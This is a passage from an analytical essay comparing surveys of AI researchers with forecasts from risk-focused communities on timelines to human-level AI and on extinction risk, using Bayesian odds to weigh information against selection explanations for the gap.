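The UCL survey doesn't show the same split. According to Karanam, the share who named existential risk as their main worry was about the same in industry as in academia. Industry respondents were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%). However, the survey's industry group included every kind of company, and staff of the five leading ones may have been a small part of it. The two studies were also a year apart.

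Researchers are similarly divided over whether today's methods are enough. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 21 interviewees who gave Field a clear answer, 12 expected scaling to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. AGI is a broader target than AI research, so some people could hold both views. Still, confidence in scaling appears to have been concentrated among people near the leading companies, as it apparently was when Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers in 2022.

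If the split is real, it affects how to read all the surveys. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that companies' growing secrecy could make their researchers harder to reach. If that happens, a survey of published researchers would increasingly miss the people who expect the fastest progress, and it would predict later dates than the people building the most advanced systems do, whether or not those people are right.

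Researchers' views may also vary by region. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community told Field and colleagues that most people there doubt an intelligence explosion will happen. Yet in the AI Impacts surveys, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI considerably sooner than others did. These findings could both be true, since someone can expect machines to match people at every task without expecting an intelligence explosion to follow. But the evidence about China comes from very few people.

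### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies publicly raised the concerns that Field's interviewees had voiced anonymously. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns of "a real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. By August, Field had counted 1,224 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023.

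The text calls for the means to slow down, so a person could sign it while hoping never to use them. Like the open letters of 2023, it also doesn't record the views of people who declined to sign. But it does show that some people still working at the companies, as well as outsiders and former employees, were worried about automated AI research.

A few months later, a survey seemed to show that a majority of researchers wanted to go further and slow or stop frontier AI development. Sandle (2026) reported the result on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. It is unclear who the respondents were, how many took part or how the organisers found them, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

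Without knowing who was sampled, we can't tell whether this describes AI researchers in general or a group that was already worried. Recruitment can affect the results a great deal. Field's method favoured people interested in self-improving AI, and 80% of the interviewees agreed that it is among the most urgent risks. The phrase "slowing or stopping" also groups people who want slightly more caution with people who want a ban.

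Earlier surveys found smaller shares for somewhat similar views. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress than at present would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the UCL survey of 2024, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. These two figures and the later "more than half" don't establish a rising trend, because the samples differ and disagreeing with "as quickly as possible" is a much milder position than wanting to slow down or stop. Opinion may well have moved toward slowing down after the events of 2026.

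### Forecasts against events

LEAP's date of 2050 is too far away to check, but the panel also made short-range forecasts about software. The research nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks, in hours of expert human work, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. When the eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that more than seven months of 2026 remained.

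The panel's longer forecast for software may also be too slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. According to Field, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every six months since 2019. At that pace, the length would grow from three hours in May 2026 to eight hours in early 2027. This projection is rough, and Field adds that the trend is becoming harder to measure because test tasks that take people several days are difficult to create.

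Even if the panel underestimates how fast AI will improve at software, that would not prove that it underestimates progress towards AGI, or that researchers underestimated progress towards HLMI in 2023. As Field argues, software is an unusually favourable case because developers can check automatically whether code works. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including wiring a house. In 2019, respondents who expected milestones early were also no more likely than others to expect human-level AI early.

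## Risk-focused communities' estimates and the size of the remaining gap

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. This narrowed the gap with risk-focused communities only if those communities' forecasts moved less over the same period. No survey in either year seems to have asked both groups the same timeline question, so the size of the gap depends heavily on whose forecast represents the risk-focused communities.

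### Who is risk-focused and who only overlaps

Three sets of estimates clearly come from the risk-focused communities. Ajeya Cotra wrote her best-known forecast for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people who studied long-term AI questions at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field.

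Other groups overlap only partly with these communities. Anyone can join the forecasting website Metaculus, which scores its users on accuracy. The track record of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Most of its members who forecast AI had at least read a long report on existential risk from AI, though, and the group warns that members who care about the topic may have been more likely to take part. People have argued about AI risk on the discussion site LessWrong since its early days, but in its census of late 2023 only 28% of respondents firmly called themselves effective altruists and 16% worked or studied in AI.

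| Forecaster | Risk-focused? | When | Milestone | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Yes | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Cotra | Yes | Aug 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Metaculus | Overlaps | Oct 2022 | "Strong" AGI | 2040 |
| Samotsvety | Overlaps | Jan 2023 | AGI, by a hard Turing test | 2041 |
| Metaculus | Overlaps | Early 2023 | "Strong" AGI | 2039 |
| LessWrong readers | Overlap | Late 2023 | "The singularity" | 2040 |
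| Metaculus | Overlaps | Early 2025 | "Strong" AGI | 2031 |
| Summit attendees | Yes | Feb 2026 | Over 90% of jobs automatable | 2033 |

Some of the gap between Cotra's date and the researchers' exists because they are forecasting very different milestones. Cotra's is transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while the researchers' is HLMI. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar quotes Cotra's remark that HLMI is a stronger condition, because machines that merely complement human workers could be transformative.

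### The moves that came before ChatGPT

Cotra's 2020 forecast used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, moved her median ten years earlier. She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

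The research group Epoch AI put several such forecasts side by side, which makes it possible to compare more than the medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2022 survey | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% |

The two forecasts nearly agree about 2030. Their medians are twenty years apart because they differ about the middle of the century and because the researchers had more doubt that HLMI would arrive this century at all. The researchers put about a quarter of their probability after 2100, while Cotra put 3% there. A reader who knew only the medians would probably greatly overestimate how much the forecasts differed about the next few years.

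Metaculus's forecasts also moved early. It runs two questions on AGI, and in mid-2023 the forecast for the one with the easier tests was January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, that was about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020, which must have been around 2051. Hadshar gives the forecast on 31 October 2022 as 2028, so about 23 years of the 25-year shift happened before ChatGPT was released.

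The Metaculus date for the harder question was 2040 on the same day. Hadshar quotes a forecasting team from a tournament held that year, which had noted that this date had fallen by 15 years "in recent months", to 2042. The team attributed the fall to a string of new models, including GPT-3 and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. If that figure is right, the Metaculus date had been about 2057 not long before, only three years earlier than the researchers' 2060.

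On this evidence, much of the gap between the Metaculus crowd and the researchers was new in 2022. The crowd moved its date about 15 years earlier within months, and the researchers made a similar shift by October 2023, which looks more like a delay than a lasting difference in outlook. But the evidence is one team's remark about a crowd that anyone can join, and it doesn't show whether the risk-focused communities and the researchers were ever that close.

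Claims about what the tournament's "experts" believed need caution, because its results could be used to show that experts who study catastrophic risk expect AGI sooner than AI researchers do, or that they expect it later. The tournament ended on 31 October 2022. One question asked when an advanced AI system would pass a set of demanding tests. The median answer was 2046 among the two dozen or so experts who responded and 2060 among just over 30 superforecasters. After the tournament ended, the organisers asked a different question, about AI that is cheap and fully able to replace human labour. The median expert gave that only a 25% chance by 2070, even though some of these answers came in after ChatGPT's release. Researchers in the 2022 survey had already put HLMI at 50% by 2060.

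### Samotsvety before and after ChatGPT

Among the risk-focused groups, Samotsvety comes closest to a panel survey, since almost the same people forecast twice. In the second half of 2022, they gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years (by late 2042) and a 73% chance by 2100. On 21 January 2023, eight of them averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 51% by late 2042, compared with 32% in the earlier forecast.

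The group describes its old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which understates a rise of roughly 19 points in a few months. It attributes the change to more time spent on the question, a shift towards imagining progress year by year instead of relying on general base rates, and extensive use of the latest systems. The new figures came two months before GPT-4's release.

In this series, the gap for late 2042 widened from about two percentage points before ChatGPT to about nine in 2023. The same straight-line method applied to the researchers' 2022 forecast gives about 30% by late 2042, and their figure for 2100 was 74%, so their forecast was almost the same as Samotsvety's. By October 2023 the researchers had risen to about 42% for late 2042, but Samotsvety had already reached 51% in January.

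Eight people is a small sample, and the milestones differ. Samotsvety's AGI has to fool judges who are trying to unmask it while it competes with a well-informed human who can consult experts, but it doesn't have to do any physical work. The group also calls its earlier question only "similar" to the later one. Still, the comparison shows that the 2022 gap was about twenty years if Cotra represents the risk-focused communities and about zero if Samotsvety does.

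Even Samotsvety's date for a 50% chance varies by source and method. The group's own figure, 2041, is the average of the years eight members named, while Epoch AI lists 2043. The median of the eight answers is 2038, lower than the average because two members named 2050 and 2060. Averaging the members' probabilities instead, which is closer to what AI Impacts does with researchers, gives about 2042. The spread is small compared with the differences between groups, but it is more than half the six-year gap between Samotsvety's 2041 and the researchers' 2047.

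Epoch AI also weighted the forecasts, giving Samotsvety's 0.40 and the AI Impacts survey's 0.08, so eight practised forecasters counted five times as much as several hundred researchers. If people who follow AI timelines closely commonly favoured forecasters over researchers in this way, the researchers' later dates would have done little to make anyone else's estimates later.

### The gap in years and as a ratio

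The usual way to measure the gap is to take the best-known forecast from each side in each year:

| | Researchers or experts | Other side | Years remaining | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 (AI Impacts survey) | 2040 (Cotra) | 38 and 18 | 20 years | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 2047 (AI Impacts survey) | 2039 (Metaculus) | 24 and 16 | 8 years | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 2050 (mixed expert panel) | 2033 (summit attendees) | 24 and 7 | 17 years | 3.4 |

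The ratio is included because a gap in years tends to shrink when everyone's timelines get shorter. Suppose one group expects AGI in 40 years and another in 20, and both then decide that progress is twice as fast as they had thought. Their forecasts become 20 and 10 years, so the gap halves to 10 years, but the first group still expects to wait twice as long as the second.

The table shows the gap more than halving in 2023 and then reopening, but this pattern may partly reflect changes in who was forecasting. Every row has a different forecaster on the risk-focused side, and the last row also changes the expert side. The two 2023 estimates were also made at different times. The Metaculus date of 2039 is from the start of the year, before GPT-4, while the researchers answered in October, after it, so only their estimate reflects half a year of very public progress.

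Using Metaculus throughout avoids comparing different forecasters. Its date in October 2022 was also 2040, so the 20-year gap in the first row doesn't change. Its date in October 2023 was presumably between 2039, its date in early 2023, and 2031, its date in early 2025. That would be 8 to 16 years before the researchers' 2047, so the gap probably narrowed by 4 to 12 years.

The ratio may not have shrunk. It would have been between 1.5 and 3.0 in October 2023, compared with 2.1 a year earlier. If the Metaculus date was already earlier than about 2034 by then, the ratio had grown, even though the researchers' date had moved 13 years earlier. The forecast on the easier Metaculus question moved about two years earlier between October 2022 and mid-2023, so Metaculus forecasters were also shortening their timelines.

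The LessWrong census would in principle be better, because it has asked readers for the year of "the singularity" in almost the same words since the early 2010s. Answers did move much earlier: in 2016, at least three-quarters of respondents gave a later year than the median answer in the 2022 census. But *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey* scheduled that round to open on 30 January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and *2022 Survey Results* counts only 186 respondents, compared with 3,083 in 2016. The rounds in between drew only about 300 people in 2017 and 61 in 2020, so the series can't show how much of the shift came before ChatGPT. By late 2023 the median was 2040, and the middle half of answers ran from 2033 to 2060.

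### The summit attendees' dates in 2026

The summit survey is the best recent evidence from people who are clearly risk-focused. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. The latest of the 59 answers was 2045, two years before the aggregate date that researchers gave in 2023. Respondents' close agreement on the 50% date doesn't mean that each was confident about when AGI would arrive. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster with short timelines, gave an 80% range for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195.

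The organisers' definition of AGI matters more here than in the earlier comparisons. They asked when AI could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, "better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This wording is close to that of the AI Impacts question on full automation of labor, for which the researchers' 2023 estimate was 2116. The gap is 83 years when measured against that estimate and 14 years when measured against the one for HLMI.

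Neither comparison is quite fair. Full automation of labor requires automating every occupation, and the last tenth may well be by far the hardest. But the usual comparison, with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), makes the two groups look far closer than the question with the more similar wording does.

The attendees and the mixed expert panel of 2026 answered within about three months of each other, which makes their estimates easier to compare. The attendees gave an earlier date even though their definition of AGI includes physical work, which the panel's excludes. Several attendees wrote that robots were the limiting factor in their forecasts, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. However, the panel's definition is stricter in other ways. Its date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and without that assumption the date would fall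 in the late 2050s, making the gap about 25 years.

In 2026 there was a wide gap between safety leaders and a broad panel of experts. It will take newer forecasts from published AI researchers, collected by AI Impacts or someone else, to tell whether the gap between them and safety leaders reopened. Researchers would now have to put HLMI at 2041 or earlier to stay within eight years of the attendees, and at about 2036 to keep the ratio at 1.5. After the progress since 2023, it is easy to imagine their estimate moving another six years earlier. A move of eleven years is harder to imagine but still plausible.

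Risk-focused forecasts have also kept changing. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. These dates don't belong in the table of gaps, because automating programmers is far short of automating surgeons and electricians. But they suggest that the February 2026 estimate of 2033 may have changed by the time a researcher comes to agree with it.

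The discussion has shifted since Cotra's first forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a median in the 2050s as no longer plausible and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The researchers' estimate of 2047 is near the late end of that range.

### The gap in risk estimates

The summit attendees' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a mean of 34% and answers from 5% to 95%. The closest question put to researchers, in 2023, covered the next 100 years and had a median answer of 5%. These medians correspond to odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 19, so moving from 5% to 25% would take evidence about 6.3 times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one.

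A May 2021 survey of similar people provides a baseline for judging whether the gap has changed. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people at six organisations, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", and the median answer was 30%.

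Nine months earlier, another team had surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations. Its question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, so it should have drawn higher answers. The median was 10%.

Several things could explain the difference. Five of the 27 respondents who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. His MIRI respondents gave a mean of 80% on the second question, while those from OpenAI gave about 21%. The earlier survey also offered a fixed list of answers, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Whatever the cause, two surveys of AI risk specialists less than a year apart differed by a factor of three, which is large enough to hide any change between 2021 and 2026.

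Which researcher survey question is used matters nearly as much. The AI Impacts question about humans failing to control advanced AI is the closest match to Bensinger's second question, and its median was 10% rather than 5%.

| Risk-focused median | Researchers' median | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020: 10% | 5%, extremely bad outcome (2022) | 2.1 |
| May 2021: 30% | 5%, extremely bad outcome (2022) | 8.1 |
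| May 2021: 30% | 10%, loss of control (2022) | 3.9 |
| February 2026: 25% | 5%, extinction-level outcome within 100 years (2023) | 6.3 |
| February 2026: 25% | 10%, loss of control (2023) | 3.0 |

Whether the gap shrank or grew depends on the comparison used. If the researchers' figure is taken as 5% in both years, the gap shrank from 8.1 to 6.3 after 2021. If the best-matched question is used each time, the gap grew from 3.9 to 6.3. If the 2020 survey is the starting point, the gap tripled.

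Adjusting for the wording doesn't settle the direction either. Bensinger's questions had no time limit, and a limit would probably have lowered the answers. In the 2020 survey, the median fell from 10% to 5% when the question covered only the next 50 years. Bensinger's wording also covers more than extinction and disempowerment, since a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might still be fairly pleasant, as one respondent pointed out. Both points suggest that a question like the 2026 one would have produced less than 30% in 2021.

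However, the 2026 question asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so the median for AI alone must be 25% or lower. One attendee was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Several attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" in their own way, and one put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

There is no good evidence that the risk gap changed. The attendees' 25% lies between the medians of the two earlier surveys, and the researchers' medians stayed at 5% and 10%. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger, because the risk-focused group's estimate is higher in every pairing in the table. Even so, people in these communities have overestimated how worried their colleagues are. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk in his first question above 10%, but only 11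 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations did.

Like the researchers, the risk-focused communities seem to have shortened their timelines by years without raising their risk estimates to match. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

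## What information and selection each predict

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' timelines moved thirteen years earlier, while their risk estimates stayed about level. To see what this implies about the previous gap, we can compare it with how the information and selection explanations each predict both groups would respond to the same news. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes those predictions fairly precise.

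### Updating in odds

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is 5 chances for and 95 against, or odds of 1:19. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Imagine 100 possible futures, of which 5 end in catastrophe and 95 don't. A warning sign appears in 60% of the catastrophic futures and 20% of the safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The sign appears in 3 catastrophic futures and 19 safe ones, so someone who sees it should move from odds of 1:19 to 3:19, or from a probability of 5% to about 14%. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower it.

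### Two worked cases

Suppose first that the gap comes from information. Both groups start at odds of 1:19, or 5%, but only the risk-focused group knows an argument with a likelihood ratio of 5. That raises the group's odds to 5:19, or 21%. When the argument becomes public, the researchers multiply their odds by 5 as well, and the groups agree.

Now suppose the gap comes from selection, and neither group knows anything the other doesn't. The researchers start at odds of 1:19 and the risk-focused group at 5:19, because people who already gave higher odds joined it. Public evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 then moves the researchers to 3:19 and the risk-focused group to 15:19.

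| | Researchers | Risk-focused group | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 5% | 21% | 16 | 5 |
| Information, once the argument is public | 21% | 21% | 0 | 1 |
| Selection, after the public evidence | 14% | 44% | 30 | 5 |

In the selection case both groups respond to the evidence in the same way, yet the gap in percentage points nearly doubles. If further evidence brought the total likelihood ratio to 100, the groups would be at 84% and 96%, and the gap would shrink to 12 points while the odds ratio stayed at 5. The odds ratio is therefore the better measure of whether two groups are converging.

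If the gap comes from information, the group that already had it keeps its estimate and the other group catches up, whereas if the gap comes from selection, both groups multiply their odds by the same factor. The gap can also come from both. If the original factor of 5 combined a factor of 2 from an argument only one group knew and a factor of 2.5 from a difference in temperament, publishing the argument would reduce the odds ratio to 2.5, where it would stay.

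The model assumes that both groups assign the same likelihood ratio to the same evidence, which may be false. A chatbot that politely follows instructions could look like progress on safety to one person and like a capable system with unknown aims to another. The model also assumes that people have a probability in mind before anyone asks for it.

With those reservations, the model implies that fairly modest evidence would justify even a thirteen-year shift in timelines. Researchers gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2050 in the 2022 survey and slightly more than 50% in the 2023 survey. Their odds rose from 2:3 to a little over 1:1, so the news of the fourteen months between the surveys had a likelihood ratio of a little over 1.5.

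### The case for information

Researchers shortened their timelines soon after anyone with a web browser could see the new capabilities, which brought them closer to forecasters who had already shortened theirs. Before ChatGPT's release, Cotra had brought her forecast forward by ten years, and Metaculus forecasts had also moved much earlier. We would expect this order if those forecasters noticed something that researchers noticed later.

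The 2022 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks are also direct evidence that many researchers were missing information. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared these forecasts with what AI could already do. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander judged that AI had learned to group unfamiliar objects and write simple sorting programs by 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

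Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so taken the question to mean something harder. Alexander checks this with five of the survey's tasks that, by his judges' ruling, no system had achieved before ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the survey closed. Asking about these tasks was reasonable in summer 2022, because they had not yet been done, but respondents still put them four to ten years away. The grading is partly subjective, as he admits, but that is unlikely to explain errors this large. Many researchers in other areas, such as robot arms, apparently weren't following language models, which their work didn't particularly require.

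Bengio's change of mind fits the same pattern. He already knew the arguments about AI risk but had lacked a demonstration until ChatGPT, which produced a "visceral" reaction, according to TIME.

If a gap comes from information, someone should be able to identify that information. For timelines, it could plausibly be how much AI improves when developers simply add computing power and data. In a 2022 survey, only 17% of natural language processing researchers thought such scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field.

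The researchers were still far from caught up, though, and one comparison goes against the simplest version of the information explanation, which predicts that the better-informed group would move less. The researchers' estimate of the chance of human-level AI by late 2042 rose from about 30% to 42%, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. The estimate from the forecasters at Samotsvety, who had studied the question much more closely, rose from 32% to about 51%, a ratio of 2.2. Eight forecasters are weak evidence, but they clearly had not already reached their later view in 2022.

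### The case for selection

People who think AGI is a century away, or who expect it soon but think it will be harmless, have little reason to make AI safety a career. A person who worries mainly about biased hiring software is more likely to call herself an AI ethicist than to attend a summit on existential security. Safety leaders at a meeting would therefore give early dates and high risk estimates even if entering the field had taught them nothing. The broad group loses people by the same process, since researchers or forecasters who become very worried may leave their old field to work on AI safety.

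AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a version of this argument about an older gap, between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. In its model, a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as general optimism about technology. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to go into AGI. In a collection of public predictions, the median date AGI researchers gave for human-level AI was about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers. AI Impacts thinks selection probably explains some of this difference, but concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as a cause.

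It also argues that most of the bias should be in the smaller group. Suppose one researcher in ten works on AGI and expects it 20 years earlier than the other nine do. The average for all ten is then 2 years earlier than the majority's date and 18 years later than the AGI researcher's. If nobody has special knowledge, that average is the fair baseline, and the small group is much further from it. But machine learning researchers are themselves a small and probably optimistic part of the public, so their dates aren't a neutral standard for measuring anyone else's bias.

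Selection could explain the shape of that older gap, but so could different beliefs about the speed of progress. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic members of the two groups were only about five years apart in 2015, while the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. We would see this pattern if sceptics about AGI rarely chose to work on it. We would also see a similar pattern if one group thought progress was twice as fast, because a wait of 10 years would become 5 and a wait of 120 years would become 60.

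Selection can also happen through how people respond to the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model by Philip Trammell in which people hear the case for an unusual claim in rounds. Those who find a round unconvincing stop listening, and the rest go on to the next.

If 1,000 people start listening to a five-step case, each step convinces 80% of those who hear it, and people stop listening once they reject a step, then 410 people reach the fifth step and 328 accept it. Whether or not the conclusion is true, 80% of the people who heard the whole case believe it, and they can truthfully report that most people who engage with the arguments end up convinced. But if all 1,000 had been made to hear every step, only 33% would have accepted all five. The believers' confidence is also hard to shake, because every sceptic they meet rejected a step that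 four in five people accept.

In a comment on the post, Raemon objects that the quality of the criticism is evidence too. Over about four years, reading critics who seemed to miss the main points made him take AI risk more seriously. Noosphere89 agrees that bad criticism is some evidence but thinks the filter limits how much anyone can learn from it. The filter would produce bad criticism by itself, because people who stop at the second step have no reason to spend years perfecting a reply to the fifth, while those who stay may spend their careers on the case in favour.

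The survey evidence that best fits the selection explanation is that risk estimates did not rise when timelines shortened. In 2023, newspapers around the world covered the idea that AI could cause human extinction. If researchers had only been missing an argument that multiplied the odds of extinction by 5, and 2023 had supplied it, their median estimate would have risen from 5% to 21%, but it stayed at 5%. Even a much weaker argument should have raised estimates noticeably. For five invented respondents who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 50%, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the mean from 14% to about 18%, while the direct extinction questions allow for a rise of less than three points.

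This is evidence against the idea that researchers had never heard about the risk. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they had never worked through the reasoning, since a headline about extinction contains very little of it. It also supports the selection explanation less than it might seem to, because that explanation predicts a constant odds ratio between the two groups. The available risk surveys of safety specialists differ too much in wording and sample to show whether the ratio was constant.

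### Rival explanations

Other things could have moved the survey answers, or kept them still, without either explanation being right. Each makes its own prediction:

| Rival explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It became acceptable to voice concern | Public statements change much more than anonymous answers |
| Researchers deferred to respected colleagues who signed letters | Anonymous risk estimates rise, probably by more than timelines move |
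| New people entered the field | Newcomers differ sharply from veterans, who haven't changed their minds |
| Worried researchers moved into safety work | Average risk estimates fall among the researchers who remain |
| Survey noise | Changes are small and have no consistent direction |

The acceptability explanation fits the evidence on risk quite well. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had the stated aim of creating common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that people would know this and also know that everyone else knew it. Researchers probably lacked some of this common knowledge. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot", although the forecasts were spread over many decades. People who misjudge their colleagues' views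 this badly could easily have kept quiet about a worry that others shared.

Respondents were promised anonymity in the surveys both before and after the letters, so a change in what they were willing to say publicly should have affected signatures and interviews more than survey answers. This happened for risk, but such a change doesn't explain the shift in timelines, because the anonymous estimates moved by more than a decade.

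Deference explains the changes less well, because risk estimates stayed level. A researcher might reasonably treat Hinton's fear as evidence, but the letters and interviews were mostly about danger, so deferring to them should have raised risk estimates at least as much as it shortened timelines.

New entrants can't account for much of so quick a shift in timelines. Suppose a third of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had joined the field since the 2022 survey, which is surely too many, and the rest still expected HLMI in 2060. To bring a simple average down to 2047, the newcomers would have had to expect it in 2021, before either survey.

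When worried researchers move into safety work, the average risk estimate can fall in both groups without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nine of ten researchers put the risk at 5% and the tenth at 25%, while three safety specialists all put it at 45%. The averages are 7% and 45%. If the tenth researcher moves into safety, they fall to 5% and 40%. This effect could explain why the mean on the five-outcome question fell from 14% to 9% only if about one researcher in eight had left within fourteen months, each with an estimate of around 50%. Many people who move into safety also keep publishing at NeurIPS and ICML, so they stay in the sample.

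Noise is a good explanation for the small changes in answers to the direct extinction questions, but a very poor one for the change in the HLMI date. The objection goes deeper if, as Alexander suspects, many respondents make up a number on the spot, guided by what sounds reasonable. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years away. If he's right, the 2023 survey may have recorded a change in which numbers sound sensible, and reading precise likelihood ratios into it would be a mistake.

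### Six flat years

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI barely moved, although AI made a great deal of visible progress. This is some evidence against the information explanation, which predicts that researchers would have revised their timelines when they saw new capabilities such as GPT-3's.

One possible answer is that the progress was about what they had expected. Alexander's grading of the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks supports this, with six too early and six too late. By the same grading, the 2022 forecasts did terribly, with nine tasks achieved earlier than expected and none later. That count exaggerates how badly they did, because the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so none could have been late yet. But the forecasts still failed, because eight of the nine tasks also fell outside the range that respondents had given 90% confidence.

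The other answer is that the progress was public but not widely seen. Respondents who gave 2027 for poker had not absorbed a result from 2019. ChatGPT reached many people who don't read papers about language models. The information explanation can therefore still hold, but the information that mattered was people's own experience of using the system, not just published results.

The flat years might instead reflect a habit of placing AI milestones a constant number of years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for the narrow tasks moved three years later, about half the six years that such a habit would produce. The HLMI forecast was steadier, since the same habit would have moved it to 2067 by 2022.

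Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who took the 2022 survey had also taken the one in 2016, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for just five years, so the flat trend may not reflect how any individual's forecasts changed.

Selection also doesn't explain this period well. On the selection model, public evidence multiplies both groups' odds by the same amount. Yet in the two years or so before ChatGPT, Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters moved their timelines by ten years or more in response to public news, while the researchers, who had the same news, didn't move theirs. A difference in starting points can't explain this, so something else made one group respond to evidence that the other ignored.

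Both explanations are probably partly right, with selection coming first and producing a difference in information. People who are already inclined to worry about AGI read about every new model because each one might matter enormously, while people who think the subject is silly read about their own specialty. After a few years, the worried group knows more about the state of the art because their initial concern led them to follow it.

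### Fourteen crowded months

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters came out between the same two surveys, so the surveys can't separate the effect of new capabilities from that of new social cues. A survey in February 2023 would have measured the effect of ChatGPT before the letters, but nobody seems to have run one with these questions.

Asking respondents which models they had used and which letters they had read would have helped too. If heavy users had shortened their timelines and non-users hadn't, that would support the explanation that information about capabilities changed people's minds, although enthusiasts presumably use chatbots more anyway.

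Not following the same respondents over time obscures even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the average rose only slightly, but individual estimates changed considerably in both directions. The unchanged median estimates of extinction risk in 2022 and 2023 could conceal similar changes, with some researchers newly frightened by GPT-4 and others reassured by how well it behaved.

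The surveys also don't observe machine learning researchers and safety specialists together. The odds ratio would separate information from selection, but computing it properly requires both groups to answer the same question on the same dates, before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The series can show that researchers responded to something in those months, but not what it was or whether safety specialists would have responded to it by the same amount.

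### Two gaps with different causes

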